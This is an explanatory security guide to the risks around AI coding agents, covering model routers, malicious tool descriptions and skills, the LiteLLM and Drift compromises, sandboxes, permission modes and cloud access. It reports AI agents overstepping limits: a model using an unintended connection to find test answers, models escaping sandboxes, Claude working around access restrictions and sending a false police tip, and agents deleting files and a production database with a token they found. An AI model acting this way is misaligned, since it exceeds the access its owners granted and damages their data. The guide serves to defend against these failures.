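When an answer is streamed, an agent may start on the first tool call before the rest has arrived, so a signature at the end would come too late. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes linking each fragment of the answer to the one before it by a hash, with signed checkpoints along the way. An agent could also wait for the complete answer before acting, though this would be somewhat slower.

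Even a valid signature leaves two of the web shop's problems unsolved. In Luo and colleagues' design, the signature does not cover the explanation that accompanies a command, so a router could still mislead an owner who reads it before approving. More seriously, a signature on the answer does not protect secrets in the request, because the router has read the shop's cloud key before the provider has anything to sign. To protect the key, the shop would have to encrypt the request so that only the provider could read it, leaving only the model's name and similar routing details visible. Luo and colleagues include this encryption as an option, but it would also stop the router from reusing stored answers or converting formats.

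### Whether anyone has shipped signing

As of December 2026, no major model provider appears to offer a signature that an agent can check before executing a command. Some providers sign parts of their answers for another purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks, and that Google signs both reasoning and tool calls from its Gemini 3 models. The provider checks these signatures when the client returns them with its next request. By then the agent has already executed the command, and a router that changed the command could restore the original before the provider sees it. *Beyond Training* found no signing of individual tool calls at OpenAI or at Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models.

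Some smaller companies sign their answers. EigenLabs' documentation page *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every answer from the company's EigenAI service, covering the model, the prompt and the output. This shows that a provider can sign answers in a commercial service, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to use Claude or GPT.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't give the client a way to check the command either. Message signing is still a proposed addition to it. For example, *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard from August, wraps ordinary MCP messages in signed envelopes. Such signatures would protect the connection between the agent and its tool servers, but a router changes the command earlier, between the model and the agent, so the agent would sign the changed command and send it on.

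Providers may also have little reason to add signatures quickly. Customers who connect directly don't need them, and some of the routers that would benefit resell access against the provider's wishes. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that any workable defence has to suit the incentives of users, routers and providers, and proposes introducing protections in stages that each bring an immediate benefit.

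### Connecting directly to the provider

The web shop can avoid all of this by connecting its agent directly to the model provider. The encrypted connection then runs from the laptop to the provider, so no router can read or change anything sent over it.

| Defence | Commands changed by a router | Secrets in requests | Availability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Stops simple downloads and installations, but not an attacker who knows the rules | No protection | Developers can add one now |
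| Separate model as reviewer | Stopped 39–64% in tests | No protection | Needs its own connection to a provider |
| Anomaly screening | Flags some, with false alarms | No protection | Developers can add it now |
| Local log | Helps to trace them afterwards | Shows which credentials to replace | Developers can add one now |
| Attested router such as AEGIS | Operator cannot make changes | Operator cannot read them | AEGIS is a prototype; some companies sell designs that clients check later |
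| Provider's signature | Client detects them before execution | No protection | No major provider |
| Direct connection | No router to change them | No router to read them | Wherever the provider sells access |

A direct connection is the only option in the table that protects both commands and secrets without new technology. The owner gives up automatic fallback and has to manage a separate key for each provider. This is a minor inconvenience for a small shop that uses one or two models, but a much bigger sacrifice for people who use resold access because they cannot afford the official price or live where the provider does not sell.

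People will disagree about what counts as a direct connection. Liu and colleagues classify Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as routers, because they too sit between the customer and the model's developer. A shop that already keeps its website and customer database with Amazon adds little risk by getting its model through Amazon too.

Developers who need a router for some work can still keep it away from their credentials. The web shop could send questions about public code through a cheap router and use a direct connection for any session that deploys code or makes payments. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* recommends replacing any credential that has passed through a router the developer later distrusts, and never using auto-approval through a router someone else controls.

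## Tool servers, add-ons, packages and services that hold tokens

Connecting directly to the model provider removes the router, but the web shop's agent still depends on the registrar's tool server, a package registry and the deployment service. These services have power over the agent through the text its model reads, the code the laptop runs and the tokens they store.

### Tool servers

When an agent connects to a tool server over MCP, the server sends a name, a description and a list of arguments for each of its tools. A domain renewal tool, for example, takes a domain name and a number of years. The agent software passes this information to the model with every request so that the model can use the tools correctly. The server's operator writes the descriptions and can put anything in them. For example, the operator could add an instruction to read a settings file and include its contents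 in the next renewal request. The operator can also change a description after the agent's owner has approved the server.

The agent also relies on the results the server returns, since it can't see what happened at the registrar. If the server reports that a successful renewal failed, the agent may pay again. Even a non-malicious server can pass on a prompt injection, particularly if it fetches emails or web pages written by strangers.

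A tool server normally sees much less than a router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* notes that a tool server receives its own calls in plain text and can forge the results, while a router sees every tool call and everything else sent to the model. For example, the registrar's server has the shop's registrar token but not its cloud key. It would have to trick the model into sending the cloud key, whereas a router can copy it from the traffic.

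This limit applies only to servers on other people's computers. Many tool servers are small programs that developers install on their own machines. Such a program can read every file its user can, unless a sandbox confines it.

### Skills and hooks

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of job, such as filling in a tax form. The agent software adds the instructions to the conversation when that job comes up. A model should treat the text of a web page as information, but it is supposed to follow a skill, so it is less likely to resist malicious instructions in one.

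A hook is a command that the agent software runs automatically at a fixed point in the loop, such as before each tool call. The policy gate that a developer adds to Claude Code is a hook. A hook copied from a stranger's project can do harm without the model requesting anything, so a reviewer that checks only the model's tool calls would miss the harm.

In early 2026, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi used an AI agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the public registry for an agent called OpenClaw. The audit, cited in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the total. Of these, 335 belonged to a single campaign. They posed as useful add-ons and told users to install a "prerequisite", which was a password-stealing program.

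The 12% is a share of the skills listed on ClawHub, not of those installed. One group can upload hundreds of similar skills, so the figure is better evidence of how easy it was to publish there than of how many authors were dishonest.

Chu describes how one malicious entry in a shared registry can reach every agent that installs community skills automatically. Checking the file's hash doesn't help, because a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the registry published, and that file may itself contain harmful instructions for the agent.

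### How attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM

A malicious package can do harm without tricking a model, because its code runs on the machine like any other program. The two malicious versions of LiteLLM released in March 2026 are the best-documented case involving agent software.

The attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner made by Aqua Security. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a privileged token from Trivy's build system in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and some of the access remained. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used that access to release a malicious version of Trivy.

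LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its own code for security problems. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) how this gave the attackers a way in. LiteLLM's build system did not pin the version of Trivy it installed, and it ran every step in one shared environment that also contained a permanent credential for publishing on PyPI. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read that credential.

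On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. They did not change the public source code, so anyone who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

Accounts differ on how the malicious LiteLLM versions were published on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attacker appeared to have bypassed the build system and uploaded the files directly. SOCRadar mentions an account in which the compromised build system published the packages itself. Liu and colleagues call the attack dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's public package instead of a private one with the same name. That doesn't fit, because the malicious versions appeared under LiteLLM's own name on PyPI, and publishing under that name requires LiteLLM's permission.

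A stolen publishing token is the best explanation for the LiteLLM releases. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the registry that received the files, attributes them to a token exposed through Trivy. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the security researcher Rami McCarthy also connected LiteLLM's build system to the Trivy attack. Dholakia and Jaff more cautiously called this explanation their current understanding while Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated.

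FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the router component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the malicious code.

Both versions looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, digital wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. DevGuard's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a copy of the Python community's advisory, adds that the malware tried to obtain new cloud tokens and read secrets from Amazon's service for storing secrets. The malware also installed a background program, disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", that fetched further instructions. On the web shop's laptop, the malware would have found the cloud credential and any registrar token saved in a settings file.

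### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM estimated that the compromised package was available for about 40 minutes and FutureSearch estimated 46, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is almost certainly right. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records that one of its engineers could still download version 1.82.8 at 11:58 UTC, 79 minutes after the first upload, and emailed PyPI then. PyPI's timeline also puts the first report 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI blocked the package 72 minutes later, at about 13:10.

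People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. The number of affected machines is unknown, because one build system can download a package many times in a day. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version instead of a specified one.

Many of the people affected probably installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions in their version requirements. The engineer's own project was safe because it was limited to older versions. But when the code editor Cursor restarted a tool server on the same laptop, the start command downloaded the server's packages again, including LiteLLM 1.82.8, which had been uploaded six minutes earlier.

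A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Each Python process it started ran the same startup file, which launched another process, until about 11,000 were running and the laptop became unusable. The engineer forced a restart and asked Claude Code to investigate. Claude Code first attributed the problem to a runaway process and reported that the suspicious code was not malware. It identified the malicious package 27 minutes into the investigation. When the engineer later reopened Cursor, the tool server triggered the malware again.

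In the headline of its analysis, SOCRadar attributes the exposure of more than 2,500 companies to the LiteLLM attack. The figure counts organisations that appear in the stolen data, not confirmed victims. SOCRadar also found that 95% of the 2,188 organisations it analysed in detail were in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed, so most of them must have been exposed through Trivy.

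The stolen credentials included publishing tokens, which attackers could use to compromise more packages. On 27 March attackers released two malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links these releases to the same campaign.

LiteLLM then separated the steps of its build system, began signing its Docker images and stopped using a permanent PyPI token. LiteLLM (2026) reports that it was still compromised a second time, on 21 October 2026, when its own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

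### Running a router moves the risk

LiteLLM's official Docker image, which many companies use to run their own router, was not affected in March because its package versions were pinned. Those companies still had to deal with flaws in the genuine software.

One of these was the August 2026 flaw that let any user with a valid key make the router send out its provider credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) explains that users could include settings in a request that changed where the router sent it. LiteLLM tried to block the dangerous settings, but its checks missed some and did not look everywhere in the request. The same gap let users send requests to internal services they could not normally reach.

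The flaw has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, or "medium", partly because an attacker needs a valid key.

LiteLLM can also connect agents to tool servers, and this feature had a more serious flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026) describes the flaw, rated 8.8 ("high"), which let an outsider open an authenticated MCP session with a made-up token. A company that runs its own router has to follow these advisories and install the fixes itself.

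### The Salesloft Drift theft

The web shop's deployment service stores a token for the shop's cloud account, and probably similar tokens for all its other customers. In August 2025 attackers exploited a similar store of customer tokens at Drift, a chat assistant owned by the software company Salesloft.

Companies put Drift on their websites to answer visitors' questions and collect sales leads. Drift saved the leads with each company's customer records in Salesforce and kept an access token for each Salesforce account. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

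The attackers searched the exported records for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords, which customers often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

According to Salesloft, Mandiant found that the attackers had been in its GitHub account between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. The tokens worked without a new login, so two-factor login did not stop the attackers, and they did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or steal any customer's password. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, which cut off both the attackers and the legitimate service.

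### Which precautions would have helped

The table shows whether each precaution would have prevented the harm in these five cases.

| Precaution | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Flaw that leaked provider keys | Malicious skills on ClawHub | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Yes | Yes | No; can delay the fix | No | No |
| Three-day update delay | Yes | Probably | No; can delay the fix | Perhaps | No |
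| Signed releases | Yes, if users checked | No | No | No | No |
| Reviewed registry | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Probably in most cases | No |
| Short-lived tokens | Probably | No | Would limit the loss | No | Only in part |

Pinning means installing one exact version of a package until the developer deliberately changes it. A good lock file also contains each package's hash, so the installer rejects a file that has changed. Version labels alone can be unreliable. TeamPCP redirected nearly all the version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, so developers who requested an old version by its label still got the malware. Pinning also has to cover the agent's tools, as the FutureSearch case shows. But a pinned router keeps its known flaws until somebody upgrades it.

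With an update delay, the installer ignores any version younger than a set age, such as the three days in PyPI's example. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions in under three hours, and reports from trusted users triggered an automatic block on the Telnyx versions in under four hours, so a three-day delay would have prevented both installations. It would probably have worked in October too, because LiteLLM published its analysis of the cause two days after the malicious release.

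A delay helps only if someone else finds the malware in time. The March malware crashed an engineer's laptop, and a quieter version might have gone undetected for more than three days. Security researchers scan new packages without waiting for a crash, but these cases don't show how quickly they would find well-hidden malware.

Delays also hold back security fixes, though some update tools exempt them. A three-day delay would have done little harm in the case of the August flaw. LiteLLM released the first fixes on 9 August and published the advisory on 26 August, so a company could still have upgraded two weeks before the flaw became public.

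A signature identifies the person or system that built a package. In March the attackers uploaded their files directly, so a user who required a signature from LiteLLM's build system would have rejected those files. The same check would have accepted the October malware, because the build system signed it. A signature on a malicious skill would likewise only identify its publisher.

Reviewers could catch many malicious skills before publication, since Yomtov's agent found hundreds on ClawHub. Review is harder at PyPI, which receives 700–800 new projects a day as well as new versions of existing ones. PyPI relies largely on outside researchers and users to report malware after publication. Review would not have helped with Drift, because it was a legitimate product. Salesforce listed it in its app store and removed it after the theft.

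Short-lived tokens would probably have prevented the March attack. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, a project's build system gets a token that soon expires, so the malicious scanner would have had no permanent credential to steal. FutureSearch argued that the scheme "would have prevented this". But LiteLLM adopted it after March and still published malware in October, because the scheme doesn't detect when an attacker has taken over the build system.

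Short-lived tokens would have helped Drift less, because services that need continuous access often store a second token that they can exchange for new short-lived ones, and a thief who takes both can do the same. Salesloft and Salesforce had to cancel both kinds. Customers could have reduced their losses by giving Drift access to fewer records and keeping passwords out of support requests. The web shop can similarly limit the access of its deployment service, which needs permission to update one site but not to read the customer database.

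## Running code: sandboxes, permission modes and secrets

A deployment service can work with a single token that has limited permissions, but a shell command on the owner's laptop normally starts with all of the owner's access, whether it came from the model, a dishonest router or a malicious package.

### What one shell command can reach

Suppose the model issues the command `npm test`. The agent software starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and passes it the command. The shell runs under the owner's user account, as the agent does. It starts npm, which runs whatever the project's settings define as "test". That program loads the shop's code and the libraries it depends on, often hundreds of them. All of this code also has the owner's access, but a person approving the command sees only `npm test`.

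Operating systems mostly grant access by account, not by program, so a testing library can open almost any file that the owner can, including the settings file with the registrar token and the keys for logging in to servers. It also inherits the shell's environment variables, named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Developers often keep keys in them. The library can connect to any internet address and to machines that are reachable only from the local network, such as a test database without a password.

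Saved logins extend this reach well beyond the laptop. The cloud provider's command-line program stores a login so that the owner needn't enter a password each time. Git, which tracks changes to the code, usually does the same for the service that hosts the code. A command can use these logins without finding or reading them, by running the programs that rely on them. An agent with an unrestricted shell can therefore do most of what the owner can do at every service the laptop is logged in to.

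### What each layer of a sandbox stops

A sandbox removes some of this access before the command starts. In Codex, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

The file layer lets commands write only to the project folder and temporary folders by default. Even inside the project, the folders that hold Git's history and Codex's own settings are read-only, so a command can't erase the history or loosen the rules for the next session. A command can still read a secret elsewhere on the laptop, so OpenAI offers a separate setting that makes chosen files unreadable.

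The process layer applies the same limits to every program the command starts. Without it, npm would be confined but the testing library might not be. On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that checks each process against a list of permitted operations. On Linux, it combines bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the computer, with seccomp, which blocks specified requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

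The network layer gives commands no network access by default. If the owner turns access on, commands can connect anywhere unless the owner also turns on a separate filter, which permits only listed domains and blocks addresses on the local network. The filter stops a command from sending a stolen key directly to an unlisted server, but not from uploading it to a permitted site that accepts files from anyone. OpenAI also warns that the filter cannot fully prevent an attacker from changing where a permitted domain name points. A secret that a command prints still gets past the network block, because the agent software must stay connected to the model and sends it each command's output.

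All three layers depend on the laptop's kernel, and a flaw in it could let a process escape. A container, a packaged environment with its own files, normally shares that kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so code inside it would also have to break the software that separates it from the laptop. The owner can copy in only the files the task needs and delete the machine afterwards, but anything copied in is exposed. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

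Sandboxes often fail because someone configured them badly. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection during a test to look up the answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of the company's own evaluations found several misconfigurations that models had exploited, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. Models can also break out of a sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had done this and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

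An owner can't do much about unknown flaws but can easily test for configuration errors. Codex includes a command that runs any program inside its sandbox. If a program started this way can open the cloud credential or load a web page, the settings are wrong.

### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, while a permission mode determines whether the command needs approval before it runs. The table compares the modes in Anthropic's *permission modes* with the settings OpenAI documents for Codex.

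| Who decides | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person, before any edit | Plan: the agent explores and proposes; edits wait until the user approves the plan | Read-only: asks before edits, commands and network use |
| A person, for most commands | Manual: asks before most edits, shell commands and network use | Untrusted: edits files freely, but asks before all commands except known-safe reads |
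| Nobody, for work in the project folder | Accept edits: edits files and runs common file commands, including deletion; asks about most others | Auto preset: edits and runs commands in the sandbox; asks before leaving it or using the network |
| A second model | Auto: a classifier reviews actions before they run | Auto-review: a reviewer agent judges requests to leave the sandbox |
| Fixed settings only | Don't ask: refuses anything not already permitted | Approval set to "never": no questions, but the sandbox still applies |
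| Almost nobody | Bypass permissions: runs nearly everything | Full access: no sandbox and no questions |

Codex and Claude Code differ more in their defaults than in the modes they list. When Codex opens a folder under version control, it recommends the Auto preset, in which the operating system confines each command and Codex asks a person only when a command needs to go beyond those limits. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced as a research preview. Claude Code's sandbox is a separate feature that users can combine with any mode. The mode that used to be the usual starting point, which asks a person for approval, is now called Manual. Fu and colleagues left it out of their tests.

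For the web shop, the two defaults protect against different things. If a testing library contains malware, Claude Code's classifier has little evidence of it, because `npm test` is an ordinary command. Codex's sandbox would prevent the malware from contacting its owner or changing files outside the project. But the sandbox would let the agent delete all the shop's working code, which is in the project folder, while a classifier might flag the deletion as something nobody had asked for. Anthropic's classifier is supposed to block actions that go beyond the user's request, involve unfamiliar systems or seem to come from hostile content. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

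Both products fail closed in at least some cases. Claude Code refuses an action if the review server returns no verdict, and Codex refuses one if its reviewer fails or takes too long. OpenAI also stresses that auto-review changes who answers an approval request but doesn't enlarge the sandbox. If the request is refused, the agent must look for a safer way or ask the user.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the operating system

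An owner can tell an agent not to touch the live site, but that instruction is only text in the model's input. The model may misunderstand it, lose track of it in a long conversation or make a mistake while trying to follow it. Prompt injection can also override it, and even if the model follows it, a router can change the command the model issues.

Rules enforced by the agent software apply whether or not the model follows its instructions. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule blocks the matching tool call in every mode, even bypass. Claude Code also ignores a project's own settings file if the file would turn on auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project cannot remove the permission prompts that way. But deny rules check the tool call, not everything that happens after it, so a rule against the delete command `rm` doesn't stop the agent from writing a script that deletes files and running it.

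If the sandbox makes a folder read-only, the operating system blocks any attempt to delete files there, whether it comes from `rm`, a script or a library.

A case from September 2026 shows the difference. A developer said on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the deletion as an allegation. The claim rests on one person's account, but the mechanism is plausible and specific.

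According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer working on software for analysing stock options asked Claude Code to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy in which 614 Windows folders were pointers to the live files. A cleanup script that Claude Code had written followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which were meant to be deleted. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss to the script's failure to recognise the pointers.

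The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something. Git could still list thousands of the lost files by name, but the script had also deleted the stored contents needed to restore them.

The developer had stated the right limit, and there is no sign that the agent meant to ignore it. A sandbox that allowed writing only to the test copy would have blocked the deletions, as long as the live files were outside that folder. A copy of the Git history on another computer would have made recovery fairly easy.

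Other users have lost even more. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar loss after two variables in the agent's work collided. Claude Code never auto-approves a command that it recognises as deleting the home folder, unless the user turns off that protection in bypass mode. But it may not recognise such a command when a script determines the folder's name only when it runs. These cases are little evidence of how often agents delete the wrong files, because people rarely post about sessions without such errors.

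### When agents work around a limit

A model can also get past a restriction while trying to finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude had exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

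In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and looked for a way around the obstacle instead of stopping, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026). Anthropic calls this persistence. The tasks had nothing to do with hacking and included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. It was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages at the time, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

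Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and knew of none that involved customer data or its own internal systems. It runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behaviour turns up. The report therefore shows that ordinary tasks can lead to such actions, but it doesn't show how often the web shop's owner should expect them.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported the suspension. Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and classifiers. Cutting internet access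 is a blunter measure that works even if the model misunderstands the task.

In one case, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly from the server. An agent that does this might well also use a token it finds on its owner's laptop.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

The most reliable protection is to keep the secret off the machine where the agent works. Codex's cloud version can use secrets and the network during setup to install what the project needs, but it removes the secrets before the agent starts. The agent then works offline by default. On a laptop, the owner can get partial protection by making credential files unreadable to the agent and starting it without keys in its environment variables.

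Some tasks do need a credential, such as a test that fetches a sample order from the shop's order system. The owner can then use a credential broker, a small program outside the sandbox that holds the credential and adds it to permitted requests:

```
Sandbox to broker:        GET /orders/test    key: placeholder
Broker to order system:   GET /orders/test    key: the real key
```

The sandbox blocks every route to the order system except the broker. When a request arrives, the broker checks the destination and the action against fixed rules. It then replaces the placeholder in the request with the real key, sends the request over its own encrypted connection and passes back the reply. The key never enters the sandbox, so it cannot appear in the conversation with the model or in a file that a malicious package reads.

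Like a router, the broker can read all this traffic, so the owner should run it or choose its operator as carefully as a router's. It must also send each credential only to the service it belongs to, which LiteLLM routers with the August 2026 flaw failed to do.

An agent can still do a lot of damage with a credential it cannot read. If the key allows its holder to delete orders, the agent can delete them through the broker, and so can anyone who controls the agent through prompt injection. Some services also let a key's holder create new keys. If the agent requests one, the reply would bring the new key into the sandbox, where the agent could read and perhaps leak it. To prevent this, the broker has to block requests for new keys, or the owner has to use a key that cannot create them.

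The broker does prevent an attacker from using a stolen copy of the key on another computer weeks later. It also gives the owner one place to log every use and cut off access.

Many developers already run something similar, called an SSH agent, without thinking of it as a risk. This program, which has nothing to do with AI, keeps the owner's server login key in memory and uses it on request, so any command that can reach the program can log in to those servers without reading the key. Programs on the same machine usually reach the SSH agent through a local connection called a Unix socket, and Codex's network filter blocks these connections unless the owner permits them.

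### A default permission set for code execution

The web shop could sensibly start by letting the agent work freely inside a small sandbox and requiring approval for any action outside it.

| Setting | Lost function |
|---|---|
| Commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders | The agent cannot install system software or change other projects |
| Git's history and the agent's settings are read-only | Saving a commit, a recorded set of changes, needs approval |
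| Credential files are unreadable, and environment variables contain no keys | Commands that rely on saved logins fail |
| The network is off, with exceptions for listed domains | New libraries, online documentation and tests of live services need an exception |
| A broker adds any credential that the tests need | Somebody has to write and maintain its rules |
| Leaving the sandbox requires approval; bypass and full access are disabled | Unattended jobs may stop halfway |
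| The project's history is also stored where the agent cannot write | The owner has to update the copy before each session |

A virtual machine is worth adding when the agent works on code from strangers. It uses more memory and takes longer to set up, and the shop's own small project may not need it.

The network limit will probably cause the most irritation. If the fix for the failing test needs a newer library, the installation fails until the owner permits the package registry, and even then the library's code runs only inside the sandbox. Codex can still look up some documentation, because it can search a stored index of web pages without giving commands network access. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes the company's policy for its own staff, which permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. An owner who keeps approving the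 same domain can add it to the list of permitted domains, which grants much less access than opening the whole network.

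## Managing cloud infrastructure

A sandbox can keep an agent away from the owner's cloud login. But an agent that deploys the web shop needs some way to change the live site. Once it has that access, the protections on the owner's laptop no longer limit the damage, because the cloud provider carries out any request that its permission rules allow.

### How the control plane decides what to allow

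Customers can manage cloud resources through a website, a command-line program or a code library, but all three call the same API on the provider's control plane (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*). An agent can usually call that API directly, so a warning that appears only on the website offers no protection.

The control plane uses the credential in every request to determine which identity sent it. An identity is an account for a person, a program or a server. A role is a named set of permissions that an identity can use, such as permission to restart the web servers in one project. If one of the identity's roles allows the requested action on the resource, the control plane carries out the action without checking whether it makes sense.

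The web shop's customer database also has its own login. Someone with enough permissions in the control plane can delete the whole database without its password, and the right database password is enough to empty every table without control plane access. The owner therefore has to limit what the agent can do in both the control plane and the database.

### Direct calls and proposed changes

An agent with a cloud credential can call the control plane directly. If the shop's site needs more memory, the agent sends a request and the change starts within seconds. This speed helps with urgent repairs, but nobody sees the request before it takes effect.

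The agent can instead propose a change to a file. With infrastructure as code, the owner describes the whole system in text files, and a tool such as Terraform or Pulumi builds it. The tool compares the files with the known state of the system, makes a plan and then sends the necessary API calls. Suppose the agent edits the files to rename the shop's database, and the provider cannot rename a database in place:

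```
Files:   database "shop-customers"
Cloud:   database "customers"
Plan:    delete "customers", create "shop-customers" (empty)
```

A one-line edit to an infrastructure file could delete every customer record, but the plan, a list of the changes the edit would make, would show the deletion before it happened. A pipeline, a series of automatic steps that runs when someone submits a change, can refuse any plan that deletes a database or hold it until a person approves. The agent only needs permission to edit the files and read the plan, and the credential that can change the live system stays with the pipeline.

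This protection disappears if the agent can edit the pipeline's rules or finds another credential. The plan may also miss changes that other people or agents are making at the same time. In an example from Li and colleagues, one agent wants to delete a server permanently while another wants to delete it and build a replacement. Depending on the order in which their requests arrive, the first agent may delete the replacement, or the second may recreate a server that was supposed to stay deleted. Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a system that detects such conflicts before the requests reach the provider. A small company can avoid most of these conflicts by letting only one agent change the live system at a time.

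Microsoft separates diagnosis from repair in a similar way for its data centre networks. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe agents that can read the core systems but not change them. When an agent has worked out a repair, it requests a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, tested and approved in advance. The agent's own access is the overlap of three sets of permissions:

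```
agent's access = what the person it works for may do
               ∩ what the agent's role allows
               ∩ what the current job allows
```

An engineer who may reconfigure any device therefore cannot pass that power on to an agent with a read-only role.

Over eight months, Microsoft's system ran 1,474 playbooks and recorded no unauthorised changes. It detected 47 attempts to gain extra permissions and blocked them all, and it refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. These figures come from Malik and colleagues, who work for Microsoft and are reporting on their own system. The figures also leave out authorised changes that turned out to be mistakes, and an agent could still request the right playbook for the wrong device.

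### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its database, which was hosted by a company called Railway. Press accounts differ on which credential the agent used. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an AWS key, but the founder and Railway both describe a Railway token. The deletion request went to Railway's API, where an AWS key would not have worked.

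The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The timeline below combines that account with later statements by Crane and Railway. The AI Incident Database also dates the deletion to 24 April.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Earlier | PocketOS creates a Railway token for adding and removing domain names, and leaves it in a file |
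| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, is working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it finds that a credential doesn't match |
| Moments later | The agent decides to delete a volume (a virtual disk), searches for a token and finds the one for domain names in an unrelated file |
| Nine seconds | A single API call deletes the production volume, and its backups disappear from view |
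| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental customers arrive to collect cars that PocketOS has no record of; Crane restores a three-month-old backup and helps rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot tell Crane whether it can recover the data |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

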